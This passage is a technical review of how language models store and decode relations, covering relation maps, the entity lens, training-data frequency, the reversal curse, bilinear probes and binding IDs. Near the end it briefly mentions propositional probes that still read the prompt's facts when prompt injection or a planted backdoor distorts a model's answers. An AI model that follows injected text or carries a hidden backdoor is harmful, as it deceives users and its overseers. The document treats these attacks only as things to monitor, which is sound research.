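Asking the language question in Italian lowered the Llama score from 0.98 to 0.90 and the Gemma score from 0.62 to 0.51. Spanish had a smaller effect in Llama but lowered the Gemma score just as much, while Chinese made little difference in either model. For truth, Valer and colleagues changed the answer options from "True" and "False" to "Valid" and "Invalid" or "Yes" and "No". Scores barely changed in Llama or in Gemma's middle layers, but varied more in Gemma's early layers. They call the overall effect of phrasing slight, so the two studies disagree less than they may seem to.

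Any disagreement probably comes from differences in the tests. Rewording a question about France's capital within English leaves the answer as "Paris", but asking in Italian what language a sentence is in changes the answer from "English" to "Inglese", and a small model may handle the Italian question less well. Hernandez and colleagues also score only facts that the model completes correctly, so a subject drops out of the test if bad wording makes the model get it wrong. Valer and colleagues score every test sentence against whatever the model answers, so erratic answers can lower the score.

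Valer and colleagues also tested Jacobian-based maps on their four questions, and the maps came close to the trained probe only for truth. For tense in Gemma, the map scored 0.48 and the probe 0.95. They conclude that the Jacobian method misses linear structure that a trained probe can find. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the Jacobian method, because the Jacobian maps used a different prompt format that biased some of the models' answers. The search for the scale factor $\beta$ also stopped at 5, which was the best value for several questions, so a larger one might have done better. Xia and Kalita needed 7 for their word pairs.

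Both studies estimated a separate map for each wording and did not apply a map from one wording to another. Similar scores across wordings therefore show that a relation is about equally linear however the prompt expresses it, but they don't show whether the wordings share a single map or whether a map is specific to its relation. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes that maps are relation-specific, based on tests that apply one relation's map to another.

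## What the affine maps pick out: a relation, a property, or what the subject already evokes

An affine map that names the right capital for 88 per cent of unseen countries may have captured the relation "capital of", or it may be doing something less specific. For example, a map estimated from landmarks and their countries gives "Italy" for the Colosseum. If the map has captured the relation, it should work for landmarks and not much else. If it extracts a more general property, the country a thing is connected with, it should also give "Italy" for pizza. Or "Italy" might already be so prominent in the hidden state at "Colosseum" that almost any map would produce it, whatever relation it was estimated from.

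### One relation's map on another relation's subjects

*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* tests how specific the maps are by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. If $f_j$ is the map for relation $j$, the results form a square matrix with entries

$$F_{j,l} = \text{share of relation } l\text{'s subjects for which } f_j \text{ gives the right object}$$

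The diagonal shows each map's score on its own relation. A high score off the diagonal means that one relation's map also works for another relation.

The scores that the study calls faithfulness measure accuracy, because they compare the maps' answers with the true objects. The study also generally trains its maps like probes, to produce the true objects, instead of computing the maps from the model's derivatives.

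On the 47 relations that Hernandez and colleagues had assembled, most of the maps for GPT-J did best on their own relation, although several scores on other relations exceeded 70 per cent. Some of this overlap has little to do with meaning. For example, the map for a word's first letter also did well on superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

A diagonal matrix can appear even if the maps extract properties rather than relations. If only one relation in the set has sports as its objects, a map that extracts "the sport connected with this" will fail on all the others and look relation-specific. The study therefore built a larger set of 79 relations, many of them chosen to share a property. The matrix for this set had blocks of high scores. Maps for relations with countries as their objects worked on one another's subjects, while maps from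 blocks with no property in common scored zero. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX showed similar blocks. The study concludes that the maps extract coarse properties and don't encode individual relations.

The country block is fairly good evidence for this because there are many countries to choose from. The gender block is weaker evidence. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic scored about 65 per cent on one another's subjects, but the only possible objects are "man" and "woman", so always giving the more common one would score at least 50 per cent. These maps clearly produce the same kind of output, but we can infer less from their scores about how much they extract from the subject.

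The blocks also didn't always match the properties that the researchers had in mind. The gender relations split into two groups, one for roles such as occupations and one for named people such as actors and authors. Relations about age, such as the names of young animals and the ages at which famous people died, didn't transfer to one another at all, so a common topic doesn't guarantee a shared map.

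### Fitting 47 maps into a million parameters

If many relations share a few properties, it should be possible to store their maps compactly. In GPT-J, one map's matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so 47 of them contain about 788 million numbers. The study replaced them with a small trained network that builds each relation's matrix out of shared parts. In its simpler form, the matrix for relation $R$ is

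$$W_R = P_o\Big(\sum_k r_k T_k\Big)P_s^T$$

Here $P_s^T$ compresses the subject's state to a few dozen numbers, the $T_k$ are small matrices, and $P_o$ expands the result to full size. All relations share these parts and differ only in the weights $r_k$, which the network computes from a vector for the relation. With 50 compressed dimensions on each side and eight shared matrices, the whole collection has about 460,000 parameters.

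Networks with fewer than a million parameters scored higher than maps computed from the Jacobian, which averaged 41 per cent. The comparison favours the networks, because they trained on many true facts and each Jacobian map was computed from only eight. On facts kept out of training, the networks did at least as well as always guessing the most common answer for 34 of the 47 relations, and worse for the other 13. On the larger set, the networks averaged 42 per cent and the constant guess averaged 30.

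Compression is also poor evidence for shared properties in particular. According to the study, the original 47 relations overlap little in meaning, yet the shared network compressed them better than separate low-rank matrices did, so the maps must have something else in common. They may all read the same few directions of the subject's state, as one would expect if the subject's most prominent attributes dominate every read-out.

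The network also produced maps for 20 relations it had not trained on. These maps beat the constant guess on 15 of the relations and the Jacobian maps on 12. However, they succeeded only when the new relation was so close to one from training that the two relations' maps were interchangeable. The network seems to have learned to choose a suitable property map, but not to construct a new one.

Arithmetic gave a different result. The study trained the network on relations from a set of 50, such as "plus 6" and "minus 3", and tested it on relations held out from training, where accuracy averaged 96 per cent. A coarse property can't explain this, since every object is a number and the same subject, 13, has to become 19 under "plus 6" and 10 under "minus 3". The map here depends on the relation. But these relations are unusually orderly. "Plus 7" falls between "plus 6" and "plus 8", so the network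 can interpolate, whereas no such order connects "chief executive of" to "currency of". The result shows that maps can be specific to a relation, as the rotations for the digits on a circle were, but it doesn't show that most maps estimated for facts are.

### Predicting faithfulness without the relation

Rohweder and colleagues asked whether the subject could explain why faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B ranges from 87.5 per cent for capitals (seven of only eight test countries) to 7.5 per cent for fathers. They tried to predict this spread using a read-out that is not given the relation.

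Their read-out, the entity lens, is the map described earlier that uses only the neutral prompt "{} is known for". For a subject with state $s$, it computes

$$\mathrm{EL}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i(s - s_i)$$

where the $s_i$ are the states of other subjects of the same type and $J_i$ is the Jacobian at each of them. They decoded the result over the vocabulary and noted where the model's answer to each relation's question ranked. For the country a city is in, the median rank was about 3. For a company's chief executive, it was about 30,000.

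Across 28 relations, these ranks predicted the faithfulness of the affine maps with a Spearman correlation of 0.74. Spearman correlation compares how the two scores order the relations. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when Rohweder and colleagues left out all the relations for any one type of subject, such as people. It rose slightly when they controlled for how common the answer tokens are and how many subjects share each object. They interpret this to mean that a relation is linearly decodable to the extent that the subject's state already evokes the answer.

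The lens's prediction fails when a relation has very few or very many possible answers. Maps for the gender of a name and the continent of a landmark were much more faithful than predicted. With so few possible answers, a map can succeed by elimination. Maps for fathers, mothers and chief executives were much less faithful than predicted. Nearly every subject has a different answer in these relations, and the maps almost never match it.

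Universities also did better than predicted, probably because so many of their names begin with "University". The map's faithfulness was 59 per cent, the same as the share of people for whom the model gave that token, so the map may have only repeated the word. A similar problem had affected two relations about presidents. OLMo's tokenizer separates a year from the space before it, so the maps matched the model perfectly by predicting a space. Rohweder and colleagues were clearly right to rescore both relations, but two relations out of 28 can change the correlation a lot, and without the correction it would have been 0.42.

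The 0.74 figure is rough for other reasons too. For each relation, Rohweder and colleagues picked the best of 36 combinations of layer and scale factor using the same subjects they then scored, which probably inflates the faithfulness scores of relations with few subjects. The correlation was lower in the six other models they tested, ranging from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69 in Gemma 2 9B. In GPT-J and Qwen3 8B, applying the unembedding matrix to the subject's state predicted faithfulness better than the lens did. In Qwen3, the correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.73 depending on the wording of the neutral prompt.

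The results also depend on the choice of reference subjects, because subtracting $s_i$ removes whatever the subject has in common with them. For a group of French speakers, the token "French" had a median rank of 47 when none of the eight references spoke French and 665 when all of them did. A version of the lens that omits the subtraction kept "French" at rank 55 even when all eight references spoke French. This version predicted faithfulness about as well, with a correlation of 0.77.

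The prominence explanation also works less well for individual facts. If it is right, the map for a relation should succeed for the subjects whose answers the lens ranks highly. But the median correlation within relations was only 0.24, and for universities it was negative. Rohweder and colleagues attribute much of this to the data. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens gives "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", apparently because the model associates the name with the rabbi Henry Sobel. Such mix-ups would weaken the correlation, but it isn't clear that they fully explain why it is so low.

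The correlation may also partly reflect a shared limitation of the method, because the lens and the affine maps both come from averaged Jacobians. If these are poor at reading out personal names, both scores will be low for fathers and chief executives, whether or not the names are prominent in the subject's state.

### How often the training text pairs subject and object

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, point to the training text to explain why a city's state would evoke its country more than a company's state evokes its chief executive. For 24 factual relations, they counted how often each subject appeared together with its object, and compared the averages with how well the relation's map could be used to edit the model's answers. They studied GPT-J and two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters.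 OLMo's developers publish its training data and intermediate versions, so the researchers could track the counts over the course of training.

Edit success correlated more strongly with the average number of subject-object co-occurrences (0.82) than with counts of subjects (0.66) or objects (0.59) alone. Average edit success exceeded 90 per cent for relations whose subjects and objects had co-occurred about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. It didn't matter when in training a relation passed the threshold. The earliest version tested had been trained on only 41 billion of 2 trillion tokens, and it already had good maps for the most frequent relations.

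Merullo and colleagues preferred edit success to faithfulness because a map can easily match a half-trained model that keeps giving the same answer. Their correlation of 0.82 is therefore not direct evidence about faithfulness. Rohweder and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between faithfulness and co-occurrence in OLMo-3-7B, well below the 0.74 for their lens. They counted pairs within whole documents and used a different correlation measure, so the two studies' figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, raw co-occurrence counts seem to explain only part of what makes a map faithful.

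Frequency could plausibly matter because training on text that often puts "Paris" near "France" builds the association into the model's state for "Paris". But frequent relations also differ from rare ones in other ways. Many are about countries, which have few possible objects and short names. Merullo and colleagues also tried to estimate frequencies in the training text from the quality of the maps. For relations kept out of the fitting, their estimates of an object's frequency were within a factor of ten about 70 per cent of the time. Their estimates of co-occurrences were little better than guessing the average, even though co-occurrences were the better predictor of edit success. They suggest that the co-occurrence counts may be too tightly clustered for the method to work.

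A model can know facts without having a good map for them, as with stars and their constellations. These pairs co-occurred only about 21 times on average. Given five worked examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84 per cent of the time, but edits based on the map succeeded 44 per cent of the time. The model must recall many of these facts in a way the map doesn't capture.

### Which part of a map holds the relation

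Whatever makes an attribute prominent, a subject's state has to be usable for several relations. Australia evokes both Canberra and Sydney, and the maps for "capital" and "largest city" each have to pick out the right one. To see how they do this, Rohweder and colleagues combined the constant $b$ from one relation's map with the subject term $\beta Ws$ from another's.

They used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, so that the "capital" and "largest city" relations always have different answers. They also used 24 athletes, with the relations "plays the sport" and "plays the position". The table gives the number of correct objects. In the entity lens column, the version of the lens without subtraction replaces the relation's own subject term.

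| Relation supplying the constant | Subjects | Own subject term | Other relation's subject term | Entity lens | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Country's largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Athlete's position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Athlete's sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

The matrix for largest cities, combined with the constant for capitals, produced as many capitals as the matrix for capitals did. The constant alone produced none, so it wasn't just supplying a common answer. For these relations, the maps seem to differ mostly in their constants, and the matrices are largely interchangeable.

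This makes sense once the map's output is written as a score for each token. If $u_t$ is token $t$'s row in the unembedding matrix, then, leaving out normalization, its score is

$$u_t \cdot (\beta Ws + b) = \beta\, u_t \cdot Ws + u_t \cdot b$$

The last term, the constant, is the same for every subject, so it can only add a fixed amount to each token's score. Plausibly, the subject term for Australia raises the scores of both "Canberra" and "Sydney", and the constant for capitals adds more to "Canberra". Chughtai and colleagues found the same kind of addition in attention heads. It makes sense that the constant carries the relation, since its formula includes the model's outputs on prompts that state the relation.

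It would also explain the country block. When a map for landmarks works on cities, its constant still favours countries, so the subject term only needs to bring out the country each city evokes. The map then behaves like a property extractor, even though its matrix may not extract anything that specific.

The samples are small, and the country maps are poor. The model correctly names all 22 capitals and largest cities, but each unmodified map got only 12 right. Rohweder and colleagues also chose the scale factor after seeing an earlier version of the experiment with many of the same subjects. When they re-estimated the constants from 500 random sets of other subjects, swapping the subject terms reduced the number of correct answers by only one or two on average. The results with the entity lens were less stable, ranging from 7 to 20 correct out of 24 for positions.

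The matrix and the constant can't play the same roles for every relation. Xia and Kalita's matrices for word forms worked almost as well without a constant, so the matrix itself must encode the relation in those cases. Grammar and arithmetic may therefore have relation-specific matrices, while many facts about named things share something closer to a general read-out of the subject.

### Facts in the vectors or facts in the weights

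Two lines of theory try to explain how a transformer could store facts in a form that such maps can read. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, treat the weights as the memory. Suppose each input $x$ has a random vector $e_x$ of length 1, and each output $y$ has a random vector $u_y$. To store the rule that $x$ goes with $f(x)$, they add up one matrix per fact:

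$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)} e_x^T$$

Multiplying $W$ by the vector for a particular input then gives

$$We_x = u_{f(x)} + \sum_{x' \neq x} (e_{x'} \cdot e_x)\, u_{f(x')}$$

The first term is the right answer. The rest is noise from the other facts, which stays small because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Nichani and colleagues prove that a matrix with $d^2$ entries can store a number of facts roughly proportional to $d^2$ if each input has a different output. They also show that a network can store facts with a subject and a relation in its attention matrices, in its MLP, or divided between them. Either way, the number of weights has to grow with the number of facts. The vector for "France" is an arbitrary label, so no probe of it could find Paris.

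Ravfogel and colleagues put the facts in the subject's vector instead. Their proof constructs a network for $N$ subjects and $R$ relations in which each subject's vector is a stack of $R$ blocks, one per relation. Block $\ell$ holds $v_\ell$, a code for the corresponding object made of entries that are $+1$ or $-1$. Attention brings this stack together with the number $j$ of the requested relation, and an MLP computes

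$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{R} \big[v_\ell - 2|j-\ell|\big]_+ - \big[-v_\ell - 2|j-\ell|\big]_+$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. For the requested block, $|j-\ell|$ is 0 and the expression returns $v_\ell$ unchanged. For every other block, the network subtracts at least 2 from entries no larger than 1, so both brackets are zero and the block disappears. The MLP selects whichever object the relation asks for without storing any facts.

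The subject vectors need only $6R\log_2 N + 1$ dimensions, or 577 for 4,096 subjects and eight relations. The attention and MLP layers need fewer weights, but the total does not fall, because the table of subject vectors now holds the facts. In this construction, the matrix of a relation's affine map picks out one block.

Trained networks seem to follow the same principle, though they can mix the blocks together. In the one-layer transformers described earlier, Ravfogel and colleagues froze the MLP and invented a new set of facts. They then computed new subject vectors that the existing linear maps would send to the new objects. Without further training, the frozen MLP correctly answered many questions about the new facts. An MLP that had memorized the old facts should have scored no better than chance.

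The two kinds of memory also make different errors when the vectors are too short to hold all the facts. With 16 relations and 48 dimensions, a network that could adjust its subject vectors answered 59 per cent of questions correctly, and 84 per cent of its errors were another attribute of the right subject. When the researchers fixed the subject vectors at random values, which forced the facts into the weights, accuracy was similar but only 39 per cent of errors were of this kind. For random wrong answers, the figure would be less than 1 per cent.

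For pretrained models, the evidence shows only that attributes can be decoded. Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages in five open models. The best layer's probe ranked the first token of the correct object highest for 33 to 66 per cent of subjects, averaged over the relations in each category and depending on the model and category. For people, the average of 1 divided by the correct token's rank rose from 0.44 at the token vectors to 0.69 at the best layer. This fits a superposition that builds up through the layers, but Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the pretrained models select from it as their small networks do.

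A large model could use both kinds of memory. Rohweder and colleagues suggest that enrichment draws on memory in the weights, and that the enriched state is a superposition from which the relation selects. One of the constructions by Nichani and colleagues has this form. Its attention weights map the subject to the sum of all its objects and the relation to the sum of all its possible answers, and the only object in both sums gets the highest score. This works because they assume that no object can answer two relations, just as no president is also a capital. If two of a subject's objects could answer the same relation, they would tie.

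### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Much of this evidence is mutually consistent. An attribute that often appears with a subject in text could become prominent at the subject's token. The matrix could then read out the prominent attributes, and the constant could favour the right kind of object. Such a map would give the right answer for its own relation and also transfer to other relations with the same kind of object.

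The explanations make different predictions for two relations that have the same subjects and the same kind of object but different answers. If the matrices are relation-specific, swapping them should swap or destroy the answers. If they only read out what is prominent, swapping them should change little. Capitals and largest cities are such a pair, but the test covered few countries and the maps were mediocre. Fathers and mothers would be a better test, since the two relations share 748 people in the dataset and all of the objects are people's names. But the maps for both match the model only about 7 per cent of the time, so there are too few correct answers to compare. Trained probes might provide better maps, but they could also learn distinctions that the model doesn't use.

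Another experiment would change how prominent a fact is without changing the relation. Merullo and colleagues propose adjusting training text so that facts pass the frequency thresholds, but so far they have only studied naturally occurring frequencies. One could train two copies of a model on the same text, but add text to one copy's training data so that each company in a random half appears with its chief executive thousands of times. If prominence is what matters, the map should improve mainly for those companies, and the entity lens should begin to find their chief executives too. If the model instead learns a linear form for the relation as a whole, the map should also improve for companies in the other half whose chief executives the model could already name.

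## Which argument holds which role

An affine map for a relation goes only from subject to object, and the investigator chooses the subject by choosing which token to read. If the investigator applied the map for a country's capital to the hidden state at "Paris" instead of "France", the map would still return an output, and that output would not show that the input was a city rather than a country.

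This causes few problems with capitals, because only a country can have one, but it matters when both arguments are of the same type, as with the user and the company in the opening sentences. Evidence about roles must then come from something that changes when the two entities swap places.

### What the direction of a map leaves open

"Has the capital" and "is the capital of" are converse relations, since one holds from France to Paris exactly when the other holds from Paris to France. But their maps aren't inverses, because each takes a middle-layer state as input and outputs a final-layer one. Inverting the map for "has the capital" turns a final-layer prediction of "Paris" into a middle-layer state for a country, while the map for "is the capital of" has to start from the middle-layer state at "Paris".

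To get from Paris to France, the investigator has to estimate a new map from prompts about cities, and the new map may be much better or worse. In GPT-J, the map for a country's capital was twice as faithful as the map for the country a city is in. (These relations are not exact converses, since the second also covers cities that are not capitals.)

"Married to" is symmetric, so it is its own converse. If the map's input and output were the same kind of vector, applying it twice should lead from one spouse to the other and back again:

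$$W(Ws+b)+b = s$$

This holds for every $s$ only if $W^2$ is the identity matrix and $Wb = -b$. A reflection meets both conditions. But maps estimated from language models don't have to meet them, so a map could give the right wife for a man and the wrong husband for her. Symmetric relations like marriage also can't be used to test roles, because both spouses have the same one.

Many-to-one relations have no unique inverse. A good map for instruments sends every trumpeter to "trumpet", so no calculation can recover the player from the instrument alone. Hernandez and colleagues can still use a truncated inverse for editing, because the edit doesn't need to identify a particular player. When they change Miles Davis's instrument to guitar, the model's hidden state for him changes only along the directions that the inverse keeps.

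### Facts that models learn in one direction only

A model's knowledge can be as one-directional as these maps. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about made-up celebrities. In some facts the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and in others the description always came first. Each group had 30 facts, with 30 paraphrases of each.

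When a question followed the order of the training sentences, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, produced the right description for 50.0 per cent of the name-first prompts and the right name for 96.7 per cent of the description-first ones. When the questions reversed the order, the scores fell to 0.0 and 0.1 per cent. After training on names followed by descriptions, the model gave the correct name no more probability than a random one when prompted with the description.

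Berglund and colleagues tried several fixes, but none worked. They added other facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible. They also varied the training settings and the size of the model, tried Llama models, and enlarged the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 examples.

The effect was weaker for real facts. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it could name them 79 per cent of the time. They then asked for the child of each parent in the resulting 1,573 pairs. GPT-4 named the child for 33 per cent of the pairs, even though one right answer in ten attempts was enough. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not her son.

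This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text. GPT-4 may also have learned to avoid questions about private individuals. But the first Llama models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child. All of these models are old, so the percentages are not a guide to current ones.

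The result fits the account of recall at the subject's final token. A sentence that names Tom Cruise and then his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, trains the model to predict her name from his, which favors making her name available at the end of "Tom Cruise". Answering the reverse question requires his name to be available at the end of "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", but the sentence doesn't train the model to predict his name from hers.

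The reversal curse does not apply to facts in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues note that GPT-4 can infer "B is A" when the prompt states that A is B. The failure therefore concerns what a model stores in its weights from training, and it gives no reason to expect trouble with a sentence in the prompt about an agent, a user and a company. Even for facts learned in training, the problem may be retrieval rather than storage. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that models which fail an open question can succeed when the same question is multiple-choice.

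Changes to training can reduce the reversal curse. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but entity names kept whole (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024). This greatly improved their scores on reversal tasks. Both methods give the model practice at predicting in the other direction, so neither result shows that a model has learned a relation it can use in both directions.

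### One matrix for both directions

Kim and colleagues looked for such a relation in small transformers that they trained from scratch. Instead of a map from subject to object, they gave each relation $r$ a matrix $M_r$ that scores a pair of entities:

$$f_r(s,o) = s^T M_r\, o$$

Here $s$ and $o$ are the states at the final tokens of the two names, taken from the same layer. The score should be 1 if the relation holds from $s$ to $o$ and 0 if it doesn't. The function is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each state when the other is held fixed.

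This form handles converses well. Because a single number equals its own transpose, $s^T M_r\, o = o^T M_r^T s$, so the transposed matrix scores the converse relation. The difference that the order of the arguments makes is

$$s^T M_r\, o - o^T M_r\, s = s^T (M_r - M_r^T)\, o$$

For a symmetric relation such as "married to", $M_r$ can equal its transpose, which makes the difference zero for every pair. $M_r$ must differ from its transpose for a directed relation such as "father of".

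The training data described 1,000 invented families of ten people, using eight relations: husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister. For half the families, Kim and colleagues left out every fact about fathers and mothers. A model could still work out those facts. For example, if A's husband is B and B's son is C, then C's father is B.

They trained 27 models of about 206 million parameters, varying the random seed and the weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero during training. Every model learned the training facts perfectly, but all those with weight decay below 1 did badly on the missing facts. With stronger weight decay, some still failed, while others got nearly all of the missing facts right.

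Kim and colleagues then compared a model without the reversal curse to one with it. In the first model, the bilinear probe identified the right relative more than 95 per cent of the time in the middle layers. A probe that recognised only the family and the relation would have scored one third. The transposed matrix for "husband" also worked as a matrix for "wife". In the second model, all the probes scored poorly.

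The affine maps did no better than chance in either model, which might suggest that linear maps are the wrong tool for relations between people. But the comparison was uneven. Kim and colleagues computed each affine map from the model's derivatives at ten facts, whereas they fitted each bilinear matrix to all the pairs among 1,250 people. The two forms are also closer than they look. The bilinear score can be written as

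$$s^T M_r\, o = (M_r^T s)\cdot o$$

so the matrix does send the subject's state linearly to a vector, which should then match the right object better than the others. What differs is where the vector lands. The affine map ends in the final layer's prediction, while the bilinear matrix ends among the middle-layer states of other people. That is why the same matrix can be used in reverse, as in the older scheme of Paccanaro and Hinton, where subjects and objects share one set of vectors.

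The structure also predicted how well edits spread to related facts. Kim and colleagues changed a woman's husband and checked whether the model also updated facts such as who the new husband's wife was. Both models accepted the direct edit, but only the successful model updated the rest. Across models, the best bilinear score correlated closely with the spread of edits ($R^2 = 0.939$), but a model that has learned how family relations fit together should do well on both measures. Kim and colleagues have not shown that the model uses the matrices, and they leave open whether similar structure exists in large pretrained models.

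### How adding vectors can lose the roles

A family fact stored in the model's weights has a fixed direction, but a text can assign the roles either way. If the model gathers the whole assignment into a single state, that state must differ between the two versions of the text.

A small numerical example shows why this isn't automatic. Represent the user by the vector $(1,0)$ and the company by $(0,1)$. If the model simply adds the entities it has read about, it gets

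$$(1,0) + (0,1) = (1,1)$$

whether the agent protects the user from the company or the company from the user. Detectors for "user" and "company" would work perfectly on this vector, and no method could recover who is protected.

Now suppose the model swaps the two coordinates of the threatening entity's vector before adding it. If the user is protected, the company's $(0,1)$ becomes $(1,0)$, and the total is $(2,0)$. If the company is protected, the user's $(1,0)$ becomes $(0,1)$, and the total is $(0,2)$. The totals now differ, so a linear probe could tell the two situations apart.

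Swapping coordinates is one example of a role-specific map. More generally, let the model multiply the protected party by a matrix $A$ and the threat by a matrix $B$. For entities $x$ and $y$, the two possible totals are $Ax + By$ and $Ay + Bx$, and the difference between them is

$$(Ax + By) - (Ay + Bx) = (A - B)(x - y)$$

The roles can be recovered only if $A$ and $B$ map the difference between the two entities, $x-y$, to different vectors. Adding a fixed label to each entity, $p$ for the protected party and $t$ for the threat, is not enough, because the totals $(x+p)+(y+t)$ and $(y+p)+(x+t)$ are equal.

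Paul Smolensky's tensor products, from 1990, are a systematic way to keep roles apart. Each role has its own vector, and the model multiplies each entity by its role vector to form a matrix, then adds the matrices. With $p = (1,0)$ for the protected party and $t = (0,1)$ for the threat, the two sentences become

$$\text{user}\,p^T + \text{company}\,t^T = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{company}\,p^T + \text{user}\,t^T = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

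Multiplying either matrix by $p$ returns the protected party, because $p$ and $t$ are perpendicular, so the other term vanishes. The drawback is the representation's size, which is the number of entity dimensions times the number of role dimensions. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) draws on this tradition of separating roles from what fills them.

Wattenberg and Viégas discuss role-specific matrices in their 2024 survey of relational composition in neural networks. Such matrices would complicate probing, because the same entity would appear along different directions in different roles. In the coordinate-swapping example, a company that poses a threat contributes the same vector as a user who needs protection, so a probe trained to detect the user in one role would respond to the company in the other.

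A transformer doesn't have to put everything into one vector, though. If it keeps the user and the company at their own tokens, it can mark each one by simply adding a label, and the labels won't merge.

### Labels that pair entities with attributes

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found labels of this kind. In a typical prompt, Alice's home is the French capital, Bob's is the Thai capital, and the question is which city Bob lives in. The model has the capitals stored from training, but it must get the pairing of people with countries from the prompt. Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30B.

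Feng and Steinhardt tested whether the model records the pairing by writing "Alice" into the state at "France". They replaced that state with the state at the first country in a prompt about different people, and kept the states at the other names and countries fixed. When asked about Alice, the model now favoured the capital of the new country, and its answer about Bob didn't change. If the copied state had contained the name of the person in the other prompt, the model should not have linked the new country to Alice.

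Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model gives each pair an abstract label, which they call a binding ID, and attaches it to both members. To answer a question about Alice, it looks for the country with the same label as hers. The label is a vector that the model adds to the rest of the state. For an attribute $a$ in pair number $k$, such as the country France,

$$\Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

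where $f_A(a)$ represents the country and $b_A(k)$ is the label. Names have labels of their own, $b_E(k)$.

If this is right, subtracting the average state of first countries from that of second countries should give the difference between their labels, because the countries themselves average out. Feng and Steinhardt estimated these differences from 500 samples. To swap the two countries' labels, they added the difference to the first country and subtracted it from the second. They did the same for names. The table shows the model's accuracy scored against the original pairing.

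| Labels exchanged | Asked about the first person (%) | Asked about the second person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Countries only | 0 | 3 |
| Names only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 97 | 99 |

Swapping one set of labels made the model pair each person with the wrong country, and swapping both sets restored the original pairing. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. This is strong causal evidence, because the swaps reversed the answers without changing the names or countries.

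The labels also carry over between tasks. With three pairs in the prompt, Feng and Steinhardt removed the labels, which reduced accuracy to about chance (33 per cent), and then added label differences estimated from a different task. Accuracy rose to 80 per cent with labels from a task about people's favourite foods and to 71 per cent with labels from a task about coloured shapes, compared with 88 per cent with labels from the original task. Labels from prompts that list all the people before all the countries gave 87 per cent, so the labels don't simply mark words in the same sentence.

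Models don't use binding IDs, the vectors that mark which items in a prompt belong together, for every task. Feng and Steinhardt gave Tulu-13B, a fine-tuned LLaMA model, multiple-choice prompts that assign a letter to each option, such as "A" to "Positive". Copying the states at the end of each option from one prompt into another was almost enough to change which letter the model chose, even though the tokens at those positions were the same in both prompts. In this task, the option's state seems to contain the letter itself.

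*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that models use three mechanisms, rather than position alone, to find the right partner in a list of pairs. The positional mechanism uses a pair's place in the order, the lexical one finds the answer through the word paired with it, and the reflexive one uses a pointer to the answer itself. In nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters and ten tasks, the positional signal worked well for pairs near the beginning or end of the context but was unreliable in the middle. Feng and Steinhardt's main experiments had two or three pairs, so they hardly tested the middle. Their labels may partly record order, since they number the pairs in order of appearance. Longer lists seem to need the lexical and reflexive mechanisms too.

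### Reading whole propositions

If a model labels its pairs, an observer can use the labels to read out the facts in the prompt. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, do this in two steps. For a prompt stating that Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, probes first detect the names and occupations at individual tokens. The method then compares the tokens within a "binding subspace", a set of directions in which the states of paired tokens are similar. "Greg" matches "nurse" better than it matches "physicist", so the method outputs the proposition WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

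The probes were trained on simple English templates but also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. They stayed accurate when prompt injection (text meant to hijack the model), a planted backdoor or gender bias kept the models' answers from reflecting the prompt. The attribute lens gave similar results on baited prompts, but here the correct information comes from the prompt. The limits are also similar. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* validates the method only in a closed world with finitely many predicates and properties.

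The order of the arguments in the output relation comes from their types. Greg is a person and nursing is an occupation, so there is only one sensible way to fill in WorksAs. Types don't settle the order for a relation such as "protects", where the method would have to choose between Protects(user, company) and Protects(company, user). A high similarity between the two tokens shows that they belong together, but a symmetric measure of similarity can't determine their order because it has the same value either way.

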